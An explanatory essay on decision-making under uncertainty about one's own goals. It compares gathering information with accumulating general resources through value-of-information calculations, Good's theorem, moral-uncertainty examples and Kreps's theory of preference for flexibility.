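# Information gathering versus resource accumulation when one is unsure of one's own goals

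## Being unsure what one wants, and two ways to respond

An agent has goal uncertainty when it does not know which of several possible goals is its own. A teenager may not know whether she would be happier as a doctor or as a musician. A foundation may have money to give away but no settled view of whose welfare matters most, and a society may be unsure what it wants from the next few centuries. Two obvious responses are to try to find out what the goal is and to accumulate money, skills and influence, which would be useful under nearly any goal. Decision theory, economics and machine learning have tools that help compare the two, including the value of information, the theory of flexibility and the tradeoff between exploring and exploiting.

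Both responses have become slogans among rationalists, a loose community of people interested in reasoning, and often in artificial intelligence, who meet on the internet forum LessWrong. One is "when you don't know what to choose, choose power". It circulates without a named author, and the wording quoted here may be from memory, because it comes from a LessWrong user, Bound_up, who was asking for the exact wording and origin. The opposite advice, "if you're uncertain, go for the knowledge", comes from a comment on the same forum, in a discussion about whether utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, should ever trade knowledge for something else.

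The case for power often rests on the fact that power is easier to give up than to gain. Singh (2022), in *A Prince, a Pauper, Power, Panama*, illustrates this with the story of a prince and a pauper who change places. The prince can put on rags whenever he likes, but the pauper can live as a prince only because the prince lets him. Singh concludes that an agent would want power almost regardless of its goals. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the prince inherited his position. Most people have to work for years to gain theirs, and the difficulty of gaining power doesn't by itself tell them whether to use those years for something else.

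The LessWrong commenter argued that hardly any resource is more valuable than knowledge over a long enough period. The commenter meant knowledge of every kind, not just knowledge of one's own goals, but conceded that it probably has diminishing returns, like most things, and that people who know enough to weigh their options with confidence should go ahead and choose. Following this advice therefore requires judging when to stop gathering knowledge.

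### What one can be unsure about

Not every hard choice involves goal uncertainty. Todd (2021), in *Moral uncertainty*, contrasts doubt about a matter of fact, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, with doubt about a moral claim, such as how much weight the interests of future generations deserve. People can also be unsure about means. For example, a traveller may be certain that she wants to reach Lisbon by Friday but not know whether the train or the plane is more likely to get her there in time. Roughly, doubts about facts and means are doubts about which outcome will follow from an act, while goal uncertainty is doubt about how good that outcome would be by the agent's own standards.

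In practice people face all of these at once. Graham's essay *When To Do What You Love* (2024) argues that when people cannot decide between interesting work and well-paid work, the options only seem tied, almost always because of ignorance. People do not know what makes them happy, what the various kinds of work are really like, or how well they could do them. Only the first of these is strictly goal uncertainty. But a student who has never been inside a hospital will find it hard to tell which of her doubts are about hospitals and which are about herself, and a month on a ward would probably reduce both.

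Goal uncertainty comes in several kinds. The simplest is an untried taste. Someone who has never eaten an oyster does not know whether she likes them, and eating one will more or less settle it. Another kind is an unsettled moral question. A man who wonders whether a chicken's suffering should count as much as similar suffering in a dog can read about chicken neurology for a year and still not know, because he lacks a judgement, whether or not he also lacks facts.

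A couple buying a house may know that they do not want children now but have no idea what they will want in eight years. They are unsure because they have to predict their own future values. They can look at what usually happens to people like them, but part of the answer does not exist yet. Unlike the oyster example, this case also raises the question of why the present couple should give any weight to the wishes of the future one.

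The goal may also belong to somebody else. A woman who shops for a sick neighbour wants to buy what the neighbour would want, but years of seeing what the neighbour buys may not be enough to work that out. If the neighbour has always bought the cheapest coffee, liking it and being short of money explain the choice equally well. The difference matters only when the shopper has to decide whether to bring something better. An AI system designed to be unsure of its user's objective is in the same position.

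Two conditions can be mistaken for goal uncertainty. The first is a conflict between goals a person knows she has. She may care about both people's welfare and their rights, and be torn when the two conflict. She has nothing more to learn about her goals, so she has to decide how much weight to give each or live with the conflict. Graham makes a similar exception for people choosing between two interests, because he thinks that choice is often hard in itself and not a sign of ignorance. The second is feigned doubt. Some people pretend to be unsure because negotiators who seem open-minded get a better hearing.

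The uncertainty can also be partial. Many people who could not say what they are ultimately working for are quite sure that they are against dementia and early death. That is enough to choose a next step if the same step is best for every goal they consider possible, but the choice is harder when the best step depends on the goal.

### Finding out and stocking up

Information gathering here means anything an agent does to reduce its goal uncertainty. It takes three main forms. Investigation means seeking new evidence, for example by trying the oyster, taking the summer job or reading about chickens. Reflection means thinking about evidence the agent already has, as when the man with the chicken question asks whether he would accept his own reasoning if the animal were a dog. Deference means leaving the decision to someone who probably knows the goal better. The shopper defers when she rings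 her neighbour and buys whatever the neighbour asks for, and she can buy the right coffee without learning why it is the right one.

The forms are not interchangeable. A person cannot learn what an oyster tastes like by reflecting. Deferring to someone is natural when the goal is theirs and they can answer questions, but it is much stranger when one is trying to work out what one will want at forty.

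General resources are means that serve many different goals: money, time, broad skills, influence. Specialised resources, such as a violinist's left-hand technique or a dentist's drill, serve one goal well and others poorly. Resources vary in how general they are and in how much effort they take to acquire. In *Power and difficulty*, a LessWrong contributor defines power as the "ability to have your way" and treats choosing a university subject as a problem of turning effort into influence efficiently. On this view, calculus is a good choice because it helps one understand many subjects and is not too much work to learn. The contributor adds that the return on effort depends on where one starts. Someone who already writes books may gain more influence from another book than from learning plumbing, and calculus itself was easy to learn only after a decade of school mathematics. For comparing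 goals, it helps to define power a little more broadly, as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. General resources give an agent this ability.

The two responses overlap. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists information among those means, along with resources and keeping one's options open. All of them increase an agent's power to achieve its goals, so on this view gathering information is already a way of pursuing power. It still differs from accumulating resources in that it changes what the agent believes about its own goal. Some activities provide both information and resources, such as a paid job in a field one is curious about.

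People who give practical advice tend to recommend both responses together. Graham tells the undecided to "get more certainty", chiefly by trying work that interests them without waiting until the end of college. He also tells them to stay upwind, meaning to make choices that leave more options open later. He advises a student torn between mathematics and economics to take mathematics, because it is easier to move from mathematics to economics than back. According to Time's summary, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, advises people to learn, build options and do good, and suggests that it would be reasonable to spend 5% to 15% of a career, or about two to six years, on learning and exploring. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that if humanity is deeply unsure of its ultimate aims, there is great value in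 preserving, and if possible improving, its ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer the future accordingly.

This is sensible advice, but "do both" is not much help to someone with one summer or one tuition fee to spend.

### A student and three degrees

Suppose a student has to choose a degree but does not know whether she would value a life in medicine or in music. She gives medicine a probability of 0.6 and music 0.4. She can enrol in medicine, enrol at a conservatoire, or take a broad degree that would still let her enter either profession, a few years late. She scores the resulting careers from 0 to 10.

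| Degree | If she values medicine (0.6) | If she values music (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Conservatoire | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Broad degree | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The last column shows each option's expected value, which is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For medicine, this is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The broad degree has the highest expected value, although it is not the best choice under either candidate goal. A cruder method is to pick the view one finds most plausible and act as if it were certain. Todd calls this "my favourite theory" and describes it as a common approach to moral questions. The student would then go straight to medical school, and the 40% chance that she wants something else would not affect the decision. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't need a common scale on which ten points of medicine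 and ten points of music are worth the same. Expected value does need one, and it is far from obvious where the student would get it.

If she follows the power maxim, she takes the broad degree, or perhaps a well-paid job, and saves money, learns to write and to handle statistics, and gets to know people. If she follows the knowledge maxim, she puts off enrolling and spends the summer finding out what she wants by volunteering in a hospital for some weeks, playing in an orchestra for others, and having a few long talks with a teacher who has known her for years. Both plans sound prudent, and which is better depends on two things that neither maxim covers.

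One is what she gives up now, which in the table is three points out of ten for a late start. If she lost five points instead, because medical schools preferred younger applicants or because her fingers never fully recovered from the missed years of practice, the broad degree would be worth only 5 and medicine would beat it. With these probabilities, she should be willing to give up at most four points to stay general.

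The comparison also depends on when her uncertainty will end. The two sevens in the table are correct only if she knows which career she wants by the time she graduates. If she doesn't, she has to guess. The sensible guess is still medicine, which is right with a probability of 0.6, so the broad degree is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. That is well below the 6 she could have had by enrolling in medicine at the start. Her degree, skills and savings are the same in both cases, so the ranking changes only because she hasn't learned what she wants.

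The value of inquiry also depends on when, if ever, she would otherwise find out what she wants. Suppose the summer of hospital work and rehearsals would settle the question for certain. She would then choose the right degree and get 10, minus whatever she lost by spending the summer that way. If she would have found out by graduation anyway, her alternative is the broad degree at 7, so the summer is worth at most 3 points. If she would otherwise never find out, her alternative is medicine at 6, so the summer is worth up to 4. Decision theorists call this difference between the expected value of choosing after learning something and that of choosing now the value of information. A real summer would settle less, and so would be worth less.

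The kinds of goal uncertainty differ a good deal on this second point. The couple with the house will learn whether they want children largely by getting older, and studying the question this year won't give them an answer much sooner, so a spare bedroom may be the better use of their money. The man with the chicken question could save for thirty years and be as unsure as when he started, unless he does some of the thinking himself. The shopper can clear up her doubt with a one-minute phone call, so it would be odd for her to build up general resources instead.

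## What it is worth to find out one's own values

The comparison that gave the student's summer of hospital work its value works for any inquiry. If *a* stands for an option and *e* for a possible finding, then

Value of information = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EV(a | e) − maxₐ EV(a)

Here EV(a | e) is the expected value of option *a* once the agent has learned *e*. The first term is the average value of the best option after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is. The second is the value of the best option today. If the student would otherwise never find out what she wants, the first term is 10 and the second is 6, so finding out is worth four points to her.

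Suppose she could take a personality test instead, and that it would leave her either 68% or 52% sure that she values medicine, with even chances. She would learn something about herself, but she would enrol in medical school either way, because medicine would still be the better bet. The average of 6.8 and 5.2 is 6, the same as before the test. Information that cannot change the choice is worth nothing in this sense, and so is information that an agent is too lazy to act on. She might still enjoy the test, but the formula does not count such benefits.

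The value of information is also different from what she gives up to get it. If a week on a ward would give her the same answer as a whole summer, she could learn just as much in far less time.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected value. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved this in a note published sixty years after his death in 1930, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to another forerunner, a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

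The proof is short. Call the option that looks best today a\*. Whatever the agent finds out, she can still choose a\*, so the best option after any finding is worth at least as much as a\* is after that finding:

maxₐ EV(a | e) ≥ EV(a\* | e), for every e

Averaging both sides over the possible findings gives the expected value of looking first on the left and EV(a\*) on the right. The right side is EV(a\*) because the present beliefs of someone who updates by Bayes' rule are the average of the beliefs she might come to hold. So looking first is worth at least as much as choosing now, and worth more if there is any chance of a finding that would make another option better.

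Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out the conditions that the proof of Good's theorem needs. Looking must be free in time and lost opportunities as well as money. It must not affect what the agent is looking at, a condition that may fail when she examines her own values, since reflection can alter them. She must maximise expected value both before and after looking, and she must update by Bayes' rule and know that she will. The possible findings must exclude one another, so that she learns exactly one of them. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* insists that the theorem is false without such conditions.

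Moral arguments rarely deliver certainty, but that alone does not stop the result from applying to them. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends it to evidence that only shifts the odds between hypotheses.

### Malaria nets or hens

Decision analysts had used the formula for doubts about facts, such as tomorrow's weather. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord applied it to doubts about morality. They define moral information as anything that ought to change a person's beliefs about a fundamental moral question, including experiences, arguments and intuitions.

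The main example is a foundation with $10 million and two possible grants. One pays for malaria nets and provides one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in very good health, for every $100. The other pays for campaigns against keeping laying hens in cages and gives 3,800 hens a cage-free life of about one year for every $100. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that keeping hens out of cages has no moral value. She gives the remaining 1% to the view that a cage-free year for one hen is worth a hundredth of a QALY.

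| Grant | If hens do not matter (0.99) | If hens matter (0.01) | Expected value in QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 0 | 3,800,000 | 38,000 |

Given her current beliefs, she should pay for nets. If she could learn the truth about hens, there is a 99% chance she would still pay for nets and a 1% chance she would switch and gain 3.7 million QALYs. Perfect information is therefore worth 37,000 QALYs. At $100 per QALY, that is equivalent to adding $3.7 million to her $10 million budget. If she has to pay for the information from that budget, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of it, because the information makes each remaining dollar do 1.37 times as much good on average, and 0.73 × 1.37 is about 1. This percentage is the same for any budget only because the example has no diminishing returns; in reality, the value of information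 varies with wealth.

The costs were actual estimates from the time, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord chose credences that could have roughly matched those of the leaders of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker. They add that foundations hardly ever pay for moral evidence. Most pick a cause, such as education, and then try to do well within it.

Of course, nobody sells perfect moral information. Suppose the leader reads the philosophical literature instead, and that the weight of argument favours the true view with probability *r*, whichever view that is. If she follows the verdict, her expected gain in QALYs is

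0.01 × r × 3,700,000 − 0.99 × (1 − r) × 100,000 = 37,000r − 99,000(1 − r)

The first term is the gain from switching when hens do matter. The second is the loss from switching on a false alarm.

| Reliability of the literature | Her credence that hens matter, after a verdict for hens | Value of the study in QALYs | Share of a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 37,000 | 27% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 23,400 | 19% |
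| 75% | 2.9% | 3,000 | 2.9% |
| 70% | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |

(The book has 18.5% in the second row because it uses rounded figures.) The value reaches zero when 37,000r = 99,000(1 − r), so r = 99/136, or about 73%. The same threshold follows from her credences. The hen campaigns beat the nets only if her credence that hens matter exceeds 100,000/3,800,000 = 1/38, or about 2.6%. A literature less than 73% reliable cannot raise her credence from 1% to 2.6% even if it supports the view that hens matter, so she would ignore it.

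If the literature is 90% reliable, eleven out of every twelve verdicts in favour of hens would be wrong, because she started out so sceptical. She should still follow them, since the hens grant does 38 times as much good as the nets if hens matter. False alarms do more harm than missed truths. An extra percentage point of false alarms loses 990 QALYs, while an extra point of missed truths loses 370. It would therefore help to know whether philosophers are more likely to see a wrong where there is none or to miss a real one, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord leave open.

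So nearly everything depends on *r*, which is hard to estimate because ethical judgments can't be checked against outcomes the way weather forecasts can. The book suggests that people look at how often past study changed their minds and how much it improved their decisions. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence, with people overreacting to each new argument. The reply is that overconfidence also stops people from changing their minds when they should, as do self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo. That is fair, but it shows only that the bias could go either way, and doesn't justify a figure of 90%, or even 73%.

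Information about one's values is worth most when the decision is close and a mistake would lose a lot of value, which is not always when one is most unsure. If the foundation's leader were 50% confident that hens matter, she would already fund the cage-free campaigns, worth 1.9 million QALYs in expectation. Perfect information would add only 50,000, so she should spend no more than about 2.6% of her budget on it. That limit peaks at 49%, when her credence is 1/38 and the two grants have equal expected value.

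### Sophie's career

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also apply the formula to time. Sophie, a gifted student from a poor family, can save a hundred lives by working for a charity abroad, or become a lawyer and make life 30% better for each of 22 relatives. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they matter equally. Law has a slightly higher expected value, 660 units to 595. Knowing for certain how to weigh the two would be worth another 467 units, so she should be willing to give up as much as 41.4% of a forty-year career, or more than sixteen years, to find out by studying moral philosophy.

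They do not advise her to do this. The answer is worth sixteen years, but she might learn most of what she needs in two or three. The credences are also invented. People tend to achieve more late in their careers, so delaying the start to study cuts off the best years at the end. Studying for too long may also close some careers to her. And philosophy will give her far less than perfect information.

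Both examples compare studying with acting immediately and leave out saving. The foundation could invest its $10 million and make the grant in ten years. Sophie could practise law, put money aside, and decide at forty who should receive it. A high value of information shows that finding out is better than acting immediately, but not that it is better than building up resources that would be useful on either view.

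### Options with little evidence behind them

Someone with several open questions about her values also has to decide which to study. *The Moral Value of Information* (Askell, 2017) offers a useful argument, although it is mainly about charities. If one coin has never been tested and another has come up heads in about half of a million tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. But five heads in a row should change one's estimate a good deal for the untested coin and hardly at all for the other. Askell calls the credence about the untested coin low in resilience, meaning that new evidence is likely to move it.

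Askell argues for preferring the option with less evidence behind it, other things being equal, though people often prefer the one with more. Suppose two well-tested drugs each give a patient five more years of life on average for $100. A new drug at the same price has had only one trial and is equally likely to give two years or ten, so its average is six. A further trial, costing $5,000, would show which. If the new drug gives only two years, doctors will go back to the old drugs, and each later patient will live three years longer than on the new one. The trial is therefore worth 1.5 years per future patient, while another trial of the old drugs would be worth almost nothing. Askell says the new drug's trial is worthwhile if there are more than 2,000 patients, but on these figures 200 are enough, because the $5,000 would otherwise treat 50 people with the new drug and give them 300 years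 in total.

By the same reasoning, a person should probably study the candidate goals she has thought about least. Someone who has argued about abortion for twenty years is unlikely to be moved by one more article, but an afternoon's reading might change her view of whether insects can suffer. This argument applies only when a credence has little evidence behind it because nobody has looked. If there is no evidence to find, the credence is not low in resilience, and further study won't change it.

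### Comparing value across moral views

The foundation's calculation adds up QALYs from two moral views. That makes sense only if a QALY is worth the same on both, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord stipulate. Elsewhere in the book they explain why this matters. Someone can come to believe that animals count as much as people by deciding either that animals matter far more than they thought or that people matter far less. Both views give animals and people equal weight, but much less is at stake overall on the second.

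The choice of scale changes the foundation's calculation. Suppose that, on the view that hens matter, a QALY and a hen's year are both worth a tenth of what the example assumes. The hens grant is still 38 times as good as the nets on that view, but switching to it gains only a tenth as much, so perfect information is worth about $370,000 instead of $3.7 million. The leader can't work out which scale to use from facts about hens or malaria.

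Makins (2025) argues in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that the problem is deeper than this. Some moral views do not assign numbers to options. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid theft and murder with no measure of how much worse one is than the other. Views that do allow for numbers have no common unit, and a view on which the stakes are enormous can determine the agent's choice even if the agent is almost certain that it is false.

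One reply is that such comparisons are difficult but often possible. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, points out that people compare values across their own lives. Someone who has changed her mind about a moral question can often tell whether she cares about it more now than she did before. If she can compare the attitudes of her past and present selves, she can sometimes compare two moral views. But Harris also argues that no method can give every option an exact value, treat all theories consistently and still fit people's intuitions about how strong their reasons are. The value of moral information then has to be worked out case by case.

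Makins would replace the scale by having the foundation's leader ask how much she would want each grant if she supposed that a given view were true. The answers are all her own desires, so they share a unit, and she can give them for the Ten Commandments too. This method suits the study of goal uncertainty well because it is about what the agent wants. But it is demanding, because a person who doesn't know what she values may also not know what she would want if she supposed that hens matter.

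It seems safest to try several scales. The case for study is strong if the information is worth more than it costs on every scale the agent finds reasonable. If the information is worth $370,000 on one scale and $3.7 million on another, a $50,000 literature review is worth its price on both, but a $2 million institute is worth its price only on the second.

### Moral doubt and factual doubt

The calculation also treats a 1% credence that hens matter like a 1% chance of rain. The main argument for this is that people use the same rules for doubts about weather, elections and share prices, so critics must explain why moral doubts are different. Makins adds that people wear seatbelts even though they don't expect to crash, and that a small chance of doing something terrible seems to call for the same caution.

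Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson disagree. They hold that people ought to do what the true moral view requires, regardless of what they believe. On that account, the leader's 1% doesn't affect which grant she ought to make. They may be right, but she still has to decide whether to pay for a study, and she can rely only on her credences because she can't look up the true view first.

Others think she should act on her favourite theory alone, which would make moral inquiry nearly worthless to her. Even a favourable finding from a 90% reliable literature would leave her only 8.3% confident that hens matter, so she would keep the same favourite theory and make the same grant. Perfect information could change her favourite, but she would have to decide beforehand whether to pay for it, and by her current theory, money spent on hens is wasted. This seems to count against the rule, because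 it gives people no reason to find out whether they are wrong about morality.

Good's proof assumes agents who learn by observation and already know everything that follows from their beliefs, but much moral inquiry consists of working out what follows. For example, someone who realises that his reasons for caring about dogs apply equally to pigs has observed nothing new. The formula can still give a rough estimate of what such thinking is worth, because it requires only the chance of a changed decision and the size of the gain, but it is harder to extend Good's proof to show that such thinking can't hurt.

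### People who may refuse free information

Good's conclusion sounds like common sense, but it fails for several kinds of agent, and some of them are quite ordinary.

Some people refuse to put an exact probability on a moral view. Asked how likely it is that hens matter, such a person may say "somewhere between 0.1% and 5%". Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that such people can have reason to avoid free information. Suppose one of them has no idea at all how likely it is that hens matter. She holds a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin has landed heads, and she can swap it for 40 cents. The ticket is worth 50 cents, so she keeps it. Then someone offers to tell her whether exactly one of the statements "the coin landed heads" and "hens matter" is true. Either answer would leave her with no idea how likely heads is. If she judges options by the worst probability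 she can't exclude, she would then take the 40 cents. She knows this in advance, so she would pay up to 10 cents not to be told.

Using imprecise credences instead of exact ones seems to matter more for the value of moral information than MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord allow. They say at the start of their book that nothing depends on exact credences and that imprecise ones would do as well. One reply is to choose a different decision rule for imprecise probabilities, since not every rule has this result. A simpler reply is that the leader can work out the value of a study at both ends of her range of credences and see whether her decision changes between them.

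Risk aversion causes similar trouble. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory on which a reasonable person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. To value a gamble, she starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* works through a case where this function squares the probability.

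| Lottery | State 1 (1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 |

She prefers A. Suppose she could first learn, for free, whether state 3 holds. If it does, both lotteries pay nothing. If it doesn't, states 1 and 2 have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, the value of A rises to 1.11 and that of B to 1.22, and she will take B. Looking first therefore amounts to choosing B, and since she now prefers A, she would rather not look.

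Buchak accepts that refusing information can be rational in such cases, while others take them as evidence against the theory. Ye offers a response that keeps the theory. If the agent looks first, she can still follow the plan "take A whatever I learn", which is exactly as good as choosing A now. Free information therefore never hurts people who stick to the plan that looked best beforehand. This response depends on whether it is rational to carry out a plan after it has stopped looking best, which philosophers have not settled.

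Risk aversion matters for the foundation even if its leader never refuses anything. With the same squared weights, the 1% chance of gaining 3.7 million QALYs counts for 370 QALYs instead of 37,000, and perfect information is worth $37,000 instead of $3.7 million. A 90% reliable literature is worth nothing, because a one-in-twelve chance that hens matter would no longer persuade her to switch. Squaring is a fairly strong form of caution, but the result shows how much the original figure depends on her willingness to bet on long odds.

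Other exceptions involve how people handle what they learn. In an example that Ahmed and Salow adapt, a person glances at a clock with one hand and no markings. In a small version, the hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4, and from a glance she learns only that it is at the true position or one of its two neighbours. If the hand is at an even number, two of the three positions she can't exclude are odd, and if it is at an odd number, two are even. So the glance always makes her two-thirds confident of the wrong answer, and if she can bet on odd or even at 60 cents for a $1 prize, she will lose. The example works only if she cannot tell exactly what evidence she has, and many philosophers would deny that this is possible. Ahmed and Salow claim only that it isn't obviously impossible. They suggest replacing "look before you leap" with advice to make one's action depend on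 the true answer, whether or not one ever learns it. She could do that by having a machine read the clock and place the bet.

The exception most likely to matter in practice concerns people who are unsure whether they will update correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that they can be rationally required to turn down free information. Suppose the foundation's leader reads a literature that is 70% reliable but treats it as 90% reliable. She switches to hens whenever the literature favours them, and by the formula above this loses 3,800 QALYs in expectation, or $380,000, even if the reading itself was free. This is a reason to be careful about how far to trust an argument, and people who know they are easily swayed may have reason to leave some arguments alone until they have more time.

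### Learning how to decide

People can also be unsure how much risk to take, and Harris finds that learning the answer can have negative value. For example, a theory of risk called Worse might rank a person's options just as she ranks them now, but assign each of them a lower value. If she learns that Worse is correct, every option will look less attractive to her, and she will have no better choice to make up for it, because she will do what she was going to do anyway.

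Harris then works out when information is safe for everyone, whatever their attitude to risk. After every possible message, the agent's best option must look at least as good as her best option did before. This condition is very demanding. For example, a drought forecast fails it because the farmer who hears it has worse prospects than she thought, even though she is glad to know in time to plant something hardier. Information that fails the condition would count as harmful on some attitude to risk, such as looking only at the worst case, but most people do not have that attitude.

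It is also doubtful that learning of Worse does any harm. The options are as good as before, and the person has only stopped overrating them. Harris has a stronger objection to the claim by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord that information becomes more valuable as the stakes rise. The claim holds for someone who is sure that she should maximise expected value, but if information has negative value for an agent, higher stakes make that value more negative. And a foundation leader who can't decide between expected value and squared weights doesn't know whether the truth about hens is worth $3.7 million or $37,000 to her, and she can't find out by reading about hens.

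## Why general resources need later learning

The foundation's leader could keep her $10 million for now instead of buying malaria nets or paying for a study of hens. The money could still pay for either grant later. But the economic theory of flexibility supports the power maxim less than one might expect, because the money, like the student's broad degree, helps with her doubt about what matters only if she will know more by the time she uses it.

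### Choosing a menu

The economist Tjalling Koopmans wrote an early paper on the subject, which circulated in 1962 and came out in 1964. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans described the paper as an attempt to formalise a "present preference for flexibility in future preferences". In the discussion at the same meeting, Koopmans imagined a planner who accepts a sacrifice now to "leave open more doors in the future". The planner might build factories that can make many kinds of goods, even though other factories would be cheaper if everyone already knew what the economy would produce. Koopmans thought the idea mattered in practice but was hard to formalise, and admitted that the 1962 attempt had made little progress.

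*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) looks at how people choose between menus. A menu is any set of options from which a person will later pick one, such as the careers open to someone with a certain degree or the things a sum of money can buy. A person has a preference for flexibility if she considers every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. She may also prefer two menus combined to either one alone, which would make no sense if she already knew what she would pick.

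Kreps needed one more condition, which Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers*, restate. If adding certain items to a menu makes no difference to a person, adding them must still make no difference after the menu has grown in other ways. Someone who meets both conditions chooses as if she valued each menu *A* by the formula

V(A) = Σₛ p(s) × max₍ₐ in A₎ u(a, s)

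Here *s* stands for a possible future taste, p(s) for its probability, and u(a, s) for what item *a* is worth to someone with that taste. She values a menu by finding the best item on it for each taste and adding up what those items are worth, weighted by the probability of each taste.

Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique illustrate this with a menu of three items, x, y and z. Alice knows that she prefers x to y and y to z, so the full menu is worth no more to her than x alone. Bob may share Alice's taste, or he may prefer y to x and x to z. Suppose the two tastes are equally likely and the items are worth the following to him.

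| Item | If he has Alice's taste | If he likes y best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| y | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A menu with only x is worth 8 to Bob. The full menu is worth 10, because he will order x if he has Alice's taste and y if he doesn't. He should be willing to give up as much as two points for the longer menu. All of the gain comes from y, since he would never order z. An extra option is useful to him only if it would be the best choice under one of his candidate goals.

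### If the taste never becomes known

Bob gets his 10 points only if he knows his taste when he orders. Kreps's formula has the maximum inside the sum, so Bob can pick a different item for each taste, which requires knowing which taste he has. Later work in this tradition makes the assumption explicit. In *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), for example, the decision maker expects to learn her taste before she chooses from the menu.

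If Bob will never find out, he has to order the same item whatever his taste is. The maximum then moves outside the sum:

V(A) = max₍ₐ in A₎ Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

For the full menu this is the highest number in the last column, 8, which he would also get from x alone, so the longer menu no longer has an advantage. The two points he would have given up for it equal the value of perfect information about his taste.

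An agent who will never learn her goal therefore acts like an agent who knows her goal is the average of her candidate goals. If Bob never learns his taste, he will choose between menus like someone who is sure that x is worth 8, y is worth 7 and z is worth 2.

### A tool or money

The same reasoning applies to resources. Suppose an agent has two equally likely goals and must choose between a specialised tool and some money. The tool yields 1 if it serves the true goal and 0 otherwise. The money yields 0.9 if she spends it on the true goal and 0 if she spends it on the other.

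| Resource | If she learns her goal before spending | If she never learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Money | 0.9 | 0.45 |

She has to pick the tool now, so it has a 50% chance of being the right one whether or not she learns her goal later. Taking the money gets her 0.9 for certain if she later learns her goal, but only half the time if she never learns it and has to guess.

Let *q* be her chance of learning in time. The money is worth 0.9q + 0.45(1 − q), which is more than 0.5 only if q is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. Even if she eventually gets only inconclusive evidence and acts on it, the money is worth more than 0.5 as long as she picks the true goal more than five times in nine.

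One in nine is a low bar, but it depends on the numbers. Suppose the likelier goal has probability *p*, and general resources achieve a fraction *m* of what the right specialised resource would. The general resources are better only if

q > p(1 − m) / (m(1 − p))

| Probability of the likeliest goal | Chance of learning needed if m = 0.9 | Chance of learning needed if m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (ten equally likely goals) | 1.2% | 4.8% |
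| 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 60% | 17% | 64% |
| 90% | Cannot win | Cannot win |

The third row shows the student who was 60% sure she would value medicine. Her broad degree gave her 70% of the value of the best career, so it beats medical school only if she has at least a 64% chance of knowing what she wants by graduation. Someone with ten equally likely goals can justify keeping her money even if she has very little chance of learning which one is hers. Staying general is never justified for someone who is already 90% sure of her goal and would lose a tenth of the value by doing so.

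The cases where she never learns her goal are the real test of the power maxim. If she knew her goal, the right tool would give her 1 and the money 0.9. If she will never know it, a tool gives her 0.5 and the money 0.45. Her doubt halves both figures, so the tool is still better by the same proportion. Permanent uncertainty about goals is therefore no reason to prefer general resources to specialised ones.

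She may have other reasons to keep money. Her house could burn down, or the money could earn interest. If it grows by more than a ninth before she spends it, it will be better than the tool even if she never learns her goal. But these reasons also apply to people who know exactly what they want, and the same growth would make money better than the tool for them too.

A better objection is that money is easy to divide. If she spends half on each goal, she gets 0.45 for certain, and a cautious person might prefer that to the tool's even chance of 1 or nothing. Splitting also helps if each goal has diminishing returns. If value rises with the square root of the amount spent on the true goal, half the money does about 71% as much good as all of it. She then gets 0.64 whichever goal is hers, which beats the tool's expected 0.5 even if she learns nothing. But if she could buy two half-size tools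 instead, one for each goal, she would get 0.71. Money helps here because she can divide it, and its generality adds nothing. It often has this advantage in practice, because many specialised resources, such as a medical degree, can't be usefully halved.

### Forests and motorways

Two 1974 papers reached similar conclusions about irreversible choices. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* dealt with building on wild land. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered a motorway around Paris that would cut through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their expected values make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Using expected values this way was normal practice, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in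 Environmental Economics*, remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts had done it, Fisher included.

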